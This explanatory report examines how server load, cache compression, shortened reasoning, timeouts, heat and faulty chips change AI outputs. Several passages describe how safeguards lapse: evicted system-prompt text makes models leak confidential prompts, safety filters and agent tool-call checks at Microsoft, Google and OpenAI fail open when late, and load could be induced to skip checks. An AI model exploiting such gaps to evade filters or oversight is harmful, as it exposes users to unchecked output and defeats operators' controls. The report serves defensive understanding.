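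Each score comes from a single run, and one 8-bit setting scored 4 points higher than 16 bits on MATH-500, so gaps of a few points mean little, but an 11-point gap is less likely to be chance. The last row shows that an operator can avoid most of the loss by having the model process prompts at 8 bits, though on GSM8K this reduced the speedup over the 16-bit model from 2.22 times to 1.72 times.

All three systems are research prototypes tested on fairly small models. Kurz and colleagues say that the threshold of 32 requests is specific to their model, software and GPU.

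### Answers that flip while the average holds

A small drop in average accuracy can hide many changed answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared models with their quantised versions and counted flips, meaning answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Six quantisation schemes changed accuracy by at most 2% on seven benchmarks, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only the scheme with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations caused a negligible number of flips. On GSM8K, which requires multi-step reasoning, 12% to 30% of answers flipped under two of the schemes.

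The gains and losses nearly cancel out, even though there are more ways to spoil a right answer than to repair a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's margin, the gap in probability between its first and second choices. Quantisation adds small errors, much as adding numbers in a different order does, and these can change the answer when the margin is small. Right answers usually have wide margins, so they change less often. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones.

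One 4-bit scheme therefore changed 5% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. If the model originally got 60 of 100 questions right, 3 of those answers would become wrong, and about 5 of its 40 wrong answers would change. If a third of those 5 changed to the correct option, roughly 2 would become right. The score would then fall from 60 to 59, although about 8 answers had changed.

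For someone who asks one question, whether compression flips the answer matters more than the average accuracy. The changes also affect longer text. In a test of 80 two-part conversations graded by GPT-4, compressed models with many flips did clearly worse than the originals. The models date from 2023. Larger ones flipped less, but Llama-2-70B still flipped on 3% to 8% of questions when compressed to 4 bits. The average also doesn't show whether some groups of users lose more than others.

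Flips also matter for early exit. A language model passes each token through dozens of layers, but for an easy token an intermediate layer may already predict the next one confidently, so early exit skips the remaining layers. In the usual design, the token's difficulty decides how many layers run, and load has no effect unless an operator lowers the required confidence when the queue grows. Dutta and colleagues tested a cruder version by removing the last layers of Llama-2-13B for every token. Its accuracy on MMLU barely fell, but flips rose steadily with each layer removed, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would miss the change. Load-dependent early exit, like changing precision at run time, is a research technique.

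### Compressing the KV cache

The KV cache grows with every token a model reads or writes. Once it fills the GPU's memory, new requests have to wait and the system may have to pause running ones. Compression frees memory either by quantising the cache entries or by deleting the entries for some tokens (eviction), after which the model can no longer attend to those tokens.

Quantising the KV cache seems to have little effect on accuracy. *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (2026) reports that 8-bit storage let the cache hold 1.8 to 1.9 times as much, and that no task score moved by more than the usual variation between runs. But only 16 of the tested model's 64 layers keep a KV cache, so a conventional model might be more sensitive. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) surveys stronger compression methods with similarly small reported losses, including one that shrank the cache about fivefold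 for a 0.38% drop in accuracy.

Eviction is riskier because the serving system must predict what the model will need later. Suppose a user pastes in a contract and asks about the delivery date. If the system then evicts most of the liability clause, a follow-up question about liability may get a poor answer. Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and Amo Alonso (2026), in *The risk of KV cache compression*, proved that when a model's attention can pick out individual tokens sharply, no compression method without information about future questions beats keeping a random sample in every case.

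Experiments show that compressing the cache harms some answers more than others. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *RAVEL-KV*, ran 1,331 long prompts through Mistral-7B with four eviction methods and five cache sizes, and scored each answer from 0 to 1. Across all settings combined, compression lowered the score by more than 0.10 in 16% of cases.

With a cache of 4,096 tokens, the SnapKV method lost more than 0.10 in score on only 1.1% of requests. With 256 tokens, that share rose to 16.3%, although the average score fell only from 0.51 to 0.46. For L2Norm, the weakest method, the share rose from 18% to 59%. On one request with a 512-token cache, SnapKV found the right paragraph in a long text, while the other three methods returned wrong ones. Rehman and Shafique also calculated that choosing a setting for each request with the results known in advance could discard 94% of the tokens on average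 without any loss above 0.10. Heavy eviction therefore does little harm to many requests, but they are difficult to identify in advance. A simple predictor that used only the prompt and the compression settings predicted which ones fairly well.

Eviction can also make a model fail to follow part of its instructions. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five eviction methods on two models, using 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a required language or format. As the cache shrank, compliance fell much sooner for some kinds of instruction than for others. It also fell earlier on prompts with several instructions than on prompts with one, partly because the methods deleted more of some instructions than of others.

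Chen and colleagues' main example is the system prompt, the text in which a developer tells a model how to behave in an app. They wrote system prompts that contained a task instruction and a rule against revealing the prompt, then asked the model for its instructions. As compression increased, the model still carried out its task well but increasingly revealed the prompt, because most eviction methods had deleted more of the confidentiality rule than of the task instruction. At extreme compression the leaks became rarer again, since too little of the text was left to reveal.

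When the task instruction came first, the model got worse at the task instead, so the order of two sentences in the prompt influenced which one it ignored. Deleting a more equal share of each instruction and protecting a few key words from deletion both reduced the leaks with little loss in task performance. A developer who tested such an app without compression would have no reason to expect the failure, and the app's ordinary replies would look normal.

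These experiments measure the harm from compression rather than load, because the researchers fixed the cache size in advance. Load would matter if an operator evicted more of the cache as memory filled up. Su and colleagues' *MorphServe* does the reverse, quantising layers under pressure and using the freed memory to enlarge the cache. Kurz and colleagues describe a newer system, DPS, that makes a similar exchange.

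### Reasoning for less time

Reasoning models give operators a larger saving, since they may write thousands of tokens before the answer itself. Long answers also delay other people more than their share of the work suggests. For a single server that takes requests in order, the mean wait before service is

λ · E[S²] / (2(1 − λ · E[S])),

where λ is the number of arrivals per second and S is the time a request takes. The squared term gives extra weight to long requests. Suppose 0.4 requests arrive per second, nine out of ten take 1 second, and the tenth takes 11. The mean wait is then 13 seconds. If the operator stops the long ones after 5 seconds, it falls to about 1.5 seconds, and nine out of ten users get exactly the same answer as before. *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers* (2026) goes further and looks for the best reasoning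 budget for each type of question, given its effects on accuracy and delay.

*Late but Valuable* (2026) measured how load affects thinking when there is a deadline. The experiment ran Qwen3-8B on one GPU with either 8 or 56 simultaneous requests. Under the higher load, answers with thinking took 48 seconds longer, mainly because tokens came at about half the speed. An answer of n tokens meets a deadline of s seconds only if

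n ≤ r(s − t₀),

where r is the number of tokens per second and t₀ the time of the first token. At a deadline of 45 seconds, the limit fell from about 1,500 tokens to 600, while the median thinking answer needed about 1,260. Only 1.4% of the thinking answers arrived in time. Background requests barely delayed answers without thinking, which makes turning it off an attractive response to overload.

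Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LASER*, built a research system that reduces reasoning automatically as load rises. At natural pauses in its reasoning, where the model writes a word such as "Wait", the system has it produce a trial answer and checks how confident it is. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, reasoning stops. The threshold is

0.95 − 0.04 · tanh((L − 10)/10),

where L is a smoothed count of active requests, and the system keeps the result between 0.88 and 0.97. With 10 requests the model has to be 95% confident, and with 20 about 92%.

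A second rule limits the number of reasoning steps. It starts from 10, multiplies by a factor for difficulty, and scales the limit down in proportion once more than 10 requests are active. The system estimates difficulty from the length of the prompt. A short question gets at most 6 steps on a quiet server and 3 with 20 active requests, while a long one gets at most 15 on a quiet server and 7 with 20 active requests. Prompt length is a crude measure of difficulty, since many hard problems in mathematics fit in one sentence.

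Tang and colleagues report that LASER reduced average response times by 17% to 38%, with an average loss of about one percentage point in accuracy compared with a fixed threshold. On one of the two models, the losses ranged from 1.4 to 5 points. They measured accuracy before simulating the queue, so these figures are averages and don't show how accuracy falls as the server gets busier. The simulated server was also overloaded throughout, since it finished about 0.3 reasoning requests per second and even the lightest load was 0.5. In a test with a burst of traffic, LASER raised the share of answers delivered within 30 seconds from 12% to 17.6% on one model.

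The effect of shortening reasoning also depends on how the operator does it. Asking the model to think less is imprecise. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used an average of 433 thinking tokens when asked for 256 and 735 when asked for 1,024. A hard cap sets an exact limit, but the reasoning and the answer often share it, so the model may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. Under a tight limit, switching thinking off can therefore do less harm than cutting it short. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that models did better without thinking than with it at every matched budget in its main comparison.

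In commercial products, reasoning effort is a documented setting. ChatGPT's levels run from Instant to Extra High, and OpenAI changed some default combinations of model and effort in October 2026 as part of a model rollout. A level the user picks is part of the input x. It would become a resource effect if the provider lowered that level when servers were busy, as LASER does.

Shorter reasoning may also affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. Developers train some reasoning models to consider their safety rules before they answer, which takes tokens. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that more reasoning usually made models harder to manipulate into breaking such rules, though with important exceptions. In some other experiments, very long reasoning weakened refusals. The effect of cutting reasoning under load therefore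 probably depends on the model and the request, and an operator would have to test refusals at the lowest reasoning effort the system can reach.

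## What happens to the steps around the model when time runs out?

An operator can also save time outside the model by having the surrounding software skip, shorten or replace a slow step. The model then answers from whatever information has reached it, usually as fluently as ever. For example, if the company's document search doesn't respond, a support chatbot can still write a confident paragraph about refunds.

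Most products built on a model handle a request in a chain of steps, which may include a document search, a database lookup, the model and a safety filter. Agents, which use the model to choose and run tools, have longer chains. For example, Microsoft's guardrails for agents can check the user's input, each tool call, each tool's response and the final output.

Long chains often have at least one late step. If each of six steps finishes on time for 99% of requests, all six do so for about 94%. At 95% per step, this falls to about 74%. These figures assume that delays are independent. On a strained system, delays tend to coincide, so fewer requests have a late step, but those that do may lose several steps at once.

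### A two-second budget

Suppose a bank's assistant has 2 seconds to answer (the figures are invented). Retrieval, the search for relevant documents, takes 0.3 seconds. Looking up the customer's account takes 0.2, the model 0.6 and a safety filter on the finished answer 0.3, for a total of 1.4 seconds. The model's 0.6 seconds are 0.2 before the first token and 0.005 for each of 80 tokens.

Now the document search gets busy, and retrieval takes 1.2 seconds instead of 0.3. The chain needs 2.3 seconds, and something has to give.

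| Response to the delay | Total time | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for every step | 2.3 s | The full answer, late |
| Skip the account lookup | 2.1 s | A more general answer, still late |
| Give up on retrieval after 0.9 s | 2.0 s | A fluent answer without the bank's documents |
| Cut the answer from 80 tokens to 20 | 2.0 s | One short sentence |
| Skip the safety filter | 2.0 s | The full answer, unchecked |

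If the software runs the steps in order until the time is up, it drops the filter. Because retrieval was delayed, retrieval, the lookup and the model together use exactly 2 seconds, which leaves no time for the filter, so the customer loses the safety check.

A separate time limit for each step prevents this. The other three steps need 1.1 seconds, so retrieval can have at most 0.9. But a small difference in retrieval time can then change the answer. If retrieval takes 0.85 seconds for one customer and 0.95 for the next, only the first gets an answer based on the bank's documents, even if they asked the same question.

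### Substitutes that look like real results

A partial retrieval failure can change an answer. Large document collections are often split across many machines, which search at the same time, and the software merges their results. At the deadline, it can merge the results it has. If 2 of 20 machines are late and the passage the model needs is on only one machine, the passage has a 10% chance of being missing. If it is missing, the model gets the next-best passages, which may describe last year's policy or a similar product. The user sees a normal-looking answer, perhaps with fewer citations.

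A long conversation can also exceed the time or memory available for reading it. The software may then keep only the latest messages or replace the older ones with a summary. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy in the first message and asks for a dessert recipe forty messages later. If the summary leaves out the allergy, the recipe may contain almonds, and nothing in the reply shows that the model never received the warning. Bugs can have a similar effect. In one commercial service, a caching bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning.

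When a tool times out, the effect depends on what the software returns to the model. If it returns a clear error, the model can mention the problem or try again. But some software returns an empty list, and a travel assistant that gets one from a flight search will probably tell the user there are no flights, even though the search never finished. Retrying is also risky, because a tool may finish its work after the caller has stopped waiting, so an agent that retries a booking could book the same seat twice.

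Some systems save time by reusing old answers. An approximate cache stores past questions with their answers and converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a new question is close enough to a stored one, the user gets the stored answer and the model never runs. But questions can be close in wording and topic and still need different answers. "Can I take this medicine with alcohol?" and "Can I take this medicine without food?" might match under a loose similarity threshold. An operator could loosen the threshold when the model is busy, which would produce more cached answers and more wrong matches. A user affected by a wrong match gets a fast, well-written answer to a slightly different question. As with batching, the answer depends on other people's requests, but here it also depends on what they asked.

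### Default values in scoring models

Fraud and credit models turn input features into a score. Some features come from other databases and have to arrive within a fraction of a second while a customer waits at a checkout. If one is late, the software can fill in a default value, such as zero or the average.

Take a simple fraud model in which

log-odds of fraud = −4 + 0.5 × number of payments in the past hour.

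A card with 8 payments in the past hour has log-odds of 0, which means a 50% probability of fraud. If the payment count arrives late and the software fills in 0, the probability falls to 1.8%. If the software fills in an average of 1 instead, the probability is 2.9%. A shop that blocks payments above 20% would let this payment through in either case, and its records would show an ordinary low score.

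In credit scoring, substituting a default value for a late feature can hurt the applicant. If the feature is the length of a good repayment history, a zero makes a reliable borrower look new. An average does less harm to that borrower, but it also favours applicants with short histories. Developers sometimes add a marker for missing values so that the model can learn how to treat them. This works only if values were missing for the same reasons in the training data. If a missing history in that data usually meant a new customer, the model will treat a database timeout as a sign of a new customer.

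On 18 November 2025, a misleading default affected Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. Its bot-detection model scores each request, and low scores indicate automated traffic. According to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, a database change produced a configuration file with more than 200 features instead of the usual 60, which exceeded a hard limit in Cloudflare's software.

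When a faulty file disrupted Cloudflare's bot detection, newer servers returned errors that visitors could see. ilert's *Postmortem Library* recounts that older servers kept running but gave bot scores of zero, so websites with rules against low scores treated real visitors as bots. Cloudflare's documentation says a zero means the system did not evaluate the request, but a rule that blocks every score below 30 also blocks zero unless it includes an exception. Although heavy traffic did not cause this failure, a scoring service that runs out of time can cause the same confusion if it returns a number that also looks like a result.

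### Safety filters that fail open

A safety filter is usually a separate classifier, so it can run short of capacity while the model still has plenty. According to AWS's *Quotas*, one of Amazon's guardrail-checking services allows 1,500 calls a minute by default and may reject some calls in a sudden burst even below that limit. An app that checks each prompt and each answer in separate calls would reach the limit at 750 exchanges a minute. The app then gets an error, and its developer has to decide whether the request should continue.

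Microsoft has decided for customers of Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models, that a request goes ahead even if the content filter is down or cannot finish in time. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, as it stood in April 2026, such a request "still completes without content filtering". The filter consists of classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, along with optional ones for other risks, such as attempts to get around the model's rules.

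When the filter blocks a prompt, the request fails with error code 400. When it blocks an answer, the field that explains why the text ended has the value "content_filter". When the filter does not run, the request returns the success code 200, the text and a normal reason for ending, just as it would for an answer that passed the filter. The only difference is an error object in the content_filter_results field, with the code "content_filter_error" and a message that the contents are not filtered. Microsoft advises developers to check for this object. An app that reads only the status code and the text will treat the answer as if the filter had checked it, and its users will see nothing unusual.

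Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an older version of the documentation, spells the field's name content_filter_result in the same example, without the final "s". A developer who copied that spelling could be checking a field that does not exist.

Requests can go unfiltered when the filter is late. Microsoft designed and documented this silent change, but gives neither the time limit nor the number of unfiltered requests, so its frequency is unknown.

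Google's Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and answers for its Gemini models, also fails open. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening and continues if Model Armor is not available in the region, is temporarily unreachable, or has an internal error. Google acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses. In blocking mode, the customer still gets an error for configuration problems, including quota problems, so exceeding the quota may produce an error even though an outage does not.

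Developers have to turn on Google's logging service to see the screening results. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the AI testing toolmaker Promptfoo, warns that a successful answer with no block signal does not prove that screening ran. Azure's signal is easier to find because it arrives with the answer.

Under Google's precedence rules, the platform ignores Gemini's built-in safety filters if a developer attaches a Model Armor template to a request. Google lists no exception for requests on which it then skips Model Armor, so the model's own training may be the only safeguard left. Under project-wide settings, the built-in filters run alongside Model Armor only if the developer has configured them too.

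The same filter can also fail closed. LiteLLM is a program that companies place between their apps and AI providers. If Model Armor has an error when LiteLLM calls it, LiteLLM fails the request by default, according to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*. So knowing which filter a product uses is not enough to know what happens when the filter breaks.

OpenAI offers developers a library of safety checks. By default, the library continues when a check cannot run. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, it then reports that the check did not trigger, as it does for a harmless message. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", although security engineers would call it failing open. The stricter "Fail-Secure Mode" raises an error that the developer's program has to handle.

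### Checks on what agents do

An unchecked tool call can do harm immediately, while an unchecked answer may do none until somebody acts on it. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, has a preview feature that lets a company connect its own threat-detection service. Before each tool call, the agent sends the service the recent conversation, the selected tool and its proposed inputs. The service then allows or blocks the call.

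The service has one second to respond. According to Microsoft, if it fails or is late, the agent continues by default, though an administrator can choose "Block the query" instead. The user notices nothing when the service approves a call or when it times out under the default setting.

In an example from Microsoft's guide for developers of such services, an agent is about to email a customer, with a hidden copy to hacker@evil.com. The service spots the extra address and blocks the email. If the service took 1.1 seconds to do this, the agent would by default have already sent the email.

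The more calls an agent makes, the more likely it is that at least one check will be late. If, for illustration, 1% of checks miss the deadline, an agent that makes ten tool calls per task will run at least one of them unchecked in about 10% of its tasks. This again assumes that delays are independent.

### Filters that run after the text is on screen

Chatbots usually stream their answers so people can start reading before the model has finished. A filter that checks the text before it is shown has to hold back a chunk at a time, which makes the stream slower and less smooth. Amazon and Microsoft check the text first by default, but let customers show it immediately and check it in the background.

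In Amazon's asynchronous mode, users may see inappropriate text until the filter finishes its scan and blocks the chunks that follow, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. This mode doesn't support masking personal information. A slower filter leaves more unchecked text on the screen, so exposure can grow with load even though the setting stays the same.

Microsoft promises a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly 170 words of English. In one of its published samples, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The model starts to provide them, and the filter for copyrighted text stops the stream after flagging a stretch of nearly 1,000 characters. An app can delete the text when the warning arrives, but by then a quick reader may have seen it, and a program that acts on the stream may have used it.

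Microsoft introduced this option in 2023 as a feature for trusted customers with approved uses, and customers had to apply for it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* now lists it as open to all customers. It suggests the option for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, and recommends checking answers first for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. An app's users cannot easily tell which mode its developer chose until an answer stops halfway or disappears.

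### When to let a request through

The main argument for failing open is that nearly all requests are harmless. If every request needs a working filter, the product goes down whenever the filter does. A filter that works 99.9% of the time would add almost nine hours of downtime a year. Refusing service also harms people who depend on the product, for instance to translate what a doctor is telling them.

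Cloudflare came to a similar view after its outage, writing in December 2025 that its network should have let traffic through with "a passable classification" when bot detection failed. By May 2026 it had changed its systems to keep using the last configuration that worked, which it calls "fail stale", and to fail open if there is none. This would have kept its customers' websites running, but it would also have let in some bots, with a score that did not show that the detector was broken.

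A rough calculation shows when failing open does less harm. Let p be the share of requests that the filter would rightly block, H the harm from letting one of them through, and C the harm from refusing a legitimate request. Failing open is better on average if

p · H < (1 − p) · C.

If the filter would block 1 request in 200, failing open is better as long as one harmful request does less than 199 times as much harm as one mistaken refusal. That seems likely for a chatbot that suggests recipes. It seems less likely for an agent that can transfer money, because a mistaken refusal may only delay the user by a minute, while a fraudulent transfer may cost them their savings.

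The model's training lowers H, because the model will refuse many harmful requests even without a filter. But if load has also shortened the model's reasoning, both protections may be weaker at once. The formula also treats p as fixed, but anyone who can create load may be able to influence when a check is missing.

Failing open therefore suits low-risk uses where people need an answer and can judge it themselves, such as translation, search and product support. Failing closed suits services for children and irreversible actions. The choice is harder for a chatbot that serves people in distress, because both silence and an unfiltered answer about self-harm could be dangerous. A short fixed message with a helpline number is probably better than either.

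Operators also have options between the two. They can run a simpler backup filter, such as a list of forbidden phrases, or hold the request for a few seconds and retry the check. For agents, they can set a different rule for each action, so that an agent can read a calendar without a check but has to wait for one before sending an email.

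## What do heat, deadlines and failing chips do to a model's output?

A phone, camera, robot or car that runs its own model cannot use a data centre's capacity when its own runs short. Heat usually makes such a device slower without changing what the model computes. But in a moving scene, an output that was correct for its input is wrong if it arrives late, because things have moved. Some chips also have hidden defects that produce wrong numbers without any error message, and heat can make these errors more frequent.

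### From a hot chip to a slow answer

Chips turn nearly all the power they use into heat. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to V²f, where V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency, the number of ticks per second that pace its calculations. In thermal throttling, a control program called a governor lowers the frequency, and often the voltage too, when a temperature sensor's reading reaches a set limit. The chip still does the same calculations, but more slowly.

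Suppose a camera takes 30 pictures a second and its model needs 30 milliseconds to process each one. If the chip's clock drops to 60% of its normal speed and the model slows in proportion, each picture takes 50 milliseconds, so the model can process only 20 of the 30. The software then has to skip pictures, fall further behind every second, or use a smaller model.

Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, had two phones write the same essay 20 times with one-second breaks, using a small language model at temperature zero. The iPhone 16 Pro slowed from 40.5 tokens per second to 23.7, a fall of 41.5%. Its fastest essay took 20 seconds and its slowest 35. Every essay was 819 tokens long, which is consistent with heat changing only the speed. The Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed by about 15%, but its screen was off and its settings were chosen to limit heat. The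 test covered one phone of each type, so other units may differ.

Computers in vehicles can start out much hotter. *ThermE* (Lu, Wang and Liu, 2026) cites temperatures of 61 to 80 °C for car boots in direct sunlight, where self-driving vehicles often carry their computers. The team ran the language model Qwen3-8B for 150 minutes on a Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA board for robots and vehicles, in a chamber at 48 °C. The first lasting cut in the GPU's clock speed came after 22 minutes, so a ten-minute test would have missed it. The chip had reached 98.6 °C by then. The cut was only 6.7%, but more followed. From minute 45 onwards, the wait for the first token was 2.43 times the baseline, while the time per later token rose by only 11%. The clock speed did not recover until the team restarted the board.

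Other programs on the device can use up the model's thermal margin. On the board Lu and colleagues tested, the processor and GPU share a heat sink. When they loaded only the processor, the GPU warmed by 0.72 °C for every 1 °C the processor warmed.

Throttling can change the answer itself if an app responds by switching models. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) recommends that phone assistants use a smaller model or write shorter answers once the phone reaches a set temperature. *HybridInfer* (Koul, 2026) describes a research system that can instead send a question to a larger model on a nearby computer or in the cloud, depending on the phone's temperature and the question's complexity. A question that would stay private on a cool phone may therefore leave the phone when it is hot. The phone's own model also crashed after 4 to 12 questions in a row, but similar failures occurred when the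 phone was cool, so heat was only part of the cause.

An app that switches models according to temperature also needs a reliable signal, but iPhones give apps only a coarse thermal state. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), an overheated phone regained its speed within minutes of stopping work, but the reported state took 26 minutes to return to normal. An app that relied on the reported state could keep using a weaker model long after the phone was able to run the better one.

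### When a late answer is a wrong answer

Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its software takes 300 milliseconds to find obstacles in an image. Throttling the chip to 60% of its normal clock speed stretches this to 500 milliseconds, and the car travels 4 metres in the extra 200 milliseconds. If nothing corrects for the delay, the software places a parked truck 4 metres further away than it would on a cool chip.

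The error then grows until the next result is ready. A result that took 500 milliseconds to compute is already 500 milliseconds old when it arrives, and it stays in use for another 500. Just before the update it is one second old, compared with 0.6 seconds on the cool chip, so the extra error has reached 8 metres.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss this because they compare each output with the image it came from, however long the computation took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a score called streaming accuracy, which includes the delay. For every video frame, it compares the latest output finished before that moment with where the objects are in that frame.

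They tested it on city driving videos at 30 frames per second. The scores below are average precision, a standard 0-to-100 measure of how well a detector finds objects and draws boxes around them.

| Detector | Time per frame | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, ordinary test | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| Same detector, streaming | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector on small images, streaming | 31 ms | 6.0 |
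| Medium detector, streaming | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Medium detector with larger images, scheduling and forecasting, streaming | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The accurate detector lost five-sixths of its score although it drew exactly the same boxes. The fast one kept up with the video but missed too many objects, so the best choice was a detector between the two in speed and accuracy. The best choice depends on the hardware's speed, so a detector that suits a cool chip may be too slow for a hot one.

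Forecasting helped because the software could estimate each object's speed from earlier frames and move its box forward. Even in a simulation with unlimited GPUs, the best streaming score was only 20.3, because more hardware can process more frames at once but does not remove the delay for each frame. These results come from recorded video and measure how much a delay harms accuracy, not how often delays occur in vehicles on the road.

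Later detectors have forecasting built in, which makes them vulnerable to changes in delay. According to *DaDe* (2022), a detector trained to predict only the next frame can fail badly when processing takes longer than one frame, as it can under throttling. Newer research allows for varying delays. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests driving software with random delays, and *Bend the Clock* (2026) describes a detector that predicts where objects will be when its output is ready.

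Robots have the same problem at lower speeds. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added fixed delays to models that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, mainly in simulation. When the task was to put a bowl on a plate moving at 10 centimetres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut the success rate of the model π0.5 from 71.5% to 40.5%. Picking up a moving bowl needs less precision, and success fell only from 86.5% to 74%. When the target barely moved, even a 200-millisecond delay changed the success rate by only a few percentage points. A test with stationary objects would therefore have found almost no effect.

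The delay harms the robot in two ways. The arm carries out five short actions from each plan, then stops while the model computes the next one. The average age of the image behind an action is

(H − 1)/2 + L,

where H is the number of actions and L is the delay, both counted in steps of 50 milliseconds. With five actions and no delay, the image is on average 100 milliseconds old. A delay of 100 milliseconds doubles that. The pauses also make the arm fall behind a moving target.

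The arm doesn't have to pause if it follows its old plan while the model computes the next one. With a 200-millisecond delay, this method raised π0.5's success rate at dropping an object into a moving basket from 48.5% to 81.5%. Another model, GR00T N1.7, improved only from 30% to 32%.

Data centre hardware does not necessarily help a robot, because the connection adds delay. Wen and colleagues compared hardware set-ups on the bowl-and-plate task at a slightly lower speed, using the best settings for each. The robot succeeded 95% of the time with a nearby server (38 milliseconds of delay), 84.5% with a chip on the robot (73 milliseconds) and 41.5% with a faster GPU behind a slow cloud connection (218 milliseconds).

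Some robots tolerate delay up to a threshold. The robot model in *DynamicVLA* (2026) plans 20 steps ahead and normally needs about 6 steps' worth of time to compute a new plan. By the time a plan is ready, its first 6 steps are out of date, and the robot uses another 6 while the model computes the next plan. If the delay grows to 10 steps, the outdated steps and the steps used while waiting take up all 20. Success stayed stable up to about that point and fell beyond it, because the robot had to stop and wait. A robot like this could warm up for some time with little visible effect and then get worse quickly.

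There is also some evidence from physical robots. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot moved smoothly when its model took 5 milliseconds to respond. When the researchers raised the delay to 60 milliseconds, the robot's movements became jittery and it performed much worse.

### Chips that return wrong numbers

A defective chip can return a wrong result without crashing or recording an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) described such errors at Google in processors that had passed manufacturing tests. Meta reported the problem the same year. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2023) recounts one of Meta's cases, in which a machine occasionally calculated a file's size as zero and a database lost files.

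Few chips have such defects, but large companies own enough chips to encounter them regularly. Wang and colleagues tested over a million processors at Alibaba Cloud and found that 3.6 in 10,000 produced silent errors. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate of about 10 in 10,000 for all types of computing chip at Google.

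Google also measured errors on AI accelerators by adding checks to thousands of training jobs. The median defective accelerator produced about one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checking (916,000 per billion hours). If one accelerator in a thousand is defective and produces errors at this rate, the fleet averages one wrong output per 1.1 million chip-hours.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, found a similar rate with a different method. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million monitored GPU-hours of the company's training, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. The comparison is rough because one incident can involve several wrong outputs. At ByteDance's rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days.

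The errors are hard to reproduce. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. It failed only when the inputs were within certain ranges. Training software usually has alarms for infinite or invalid values, but most of the 18 incidents did not set them off.

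When a language model is answering a question, a small error would act like the rounding errors described earlier and change a token only if two candidates were almost tied. A large error could spoil the answer. If the wrong number is stored in the KV cache, the model reuses it for every later token of that reply. The damage normally ends with the request, unless another request reuses the same cache. During training, however, a wrong number can spread into the model's weights.

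Some researchers study these effects by deliberately introducing faults, as in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026). Such experiments can show how an error changes an answer, but not how often users receive answers affected by errors. The artificial faults also need to resemble real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits and found that most of the resulting bit-flip errors changed more than one bit, so experiments that flip only one bit each time may be unrealistic.

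### Does heat cause these errors or reveal them?

Heat mostly reveals failing chips. Mitra and colleagues trace the chips' errors to manufacturing defects. Some of these defects cause errors from the start, while others develop early in a chip's life. A defective chip may get the same calculation right one time and wrong the next, partly because its voltage, frequency and temperature vary.

Heat or a dip in voltage can make a defective chip return wrong results by slowing its signals. At 2 gigahertz, a signal has 0.5 nanoseconds to get through a circuit before the next tick of the clock. Suppose it takes 0.40 nanoseconds on a healthy chip and 0.48 on a defective one (invented figures), so both chips work. If both signals then slow by 5%, the healthy chip still finishes in time, but the defective one needs 0.504 nanoseconds and can return a wrong result.

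Wang and colleagues studied 27 faulty processors closely, and on six of them the error rate rose exponentially with temperature. One failed a particular test only above 59 °C, well within its normal range, and several days of testing below that temperature produced no errors. Errors also became more frequent when the team gave the processor more work while keeping its temperature almost constant.

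Another processor had a defective core that made errors only when the other cores were busy. The cores shared a cooling system, so work on the healthy cores heated the defective one. This is direct evidence that one program's work can cause errors in another program's calculations on real hardware, but the hardware was an ordinary processor running test programs, not an AI chip answering users.

Throttling may prevent some of these errors, since it cools the chip and gives signals more time. Wang and colleagues' system similarly limits a processor's work when it gets too hot. This slows processing, which is often less of a problem in a data centre than in a car.

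The accelerator figures from Google and ByteDance come from training, so they cannot show whether an AI service gives wrong answers more often when it is busy. Finding out would require error counts from the chips that serve users, recorded with temperature and load.

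## Do commercial AI services get worse at busy hours?

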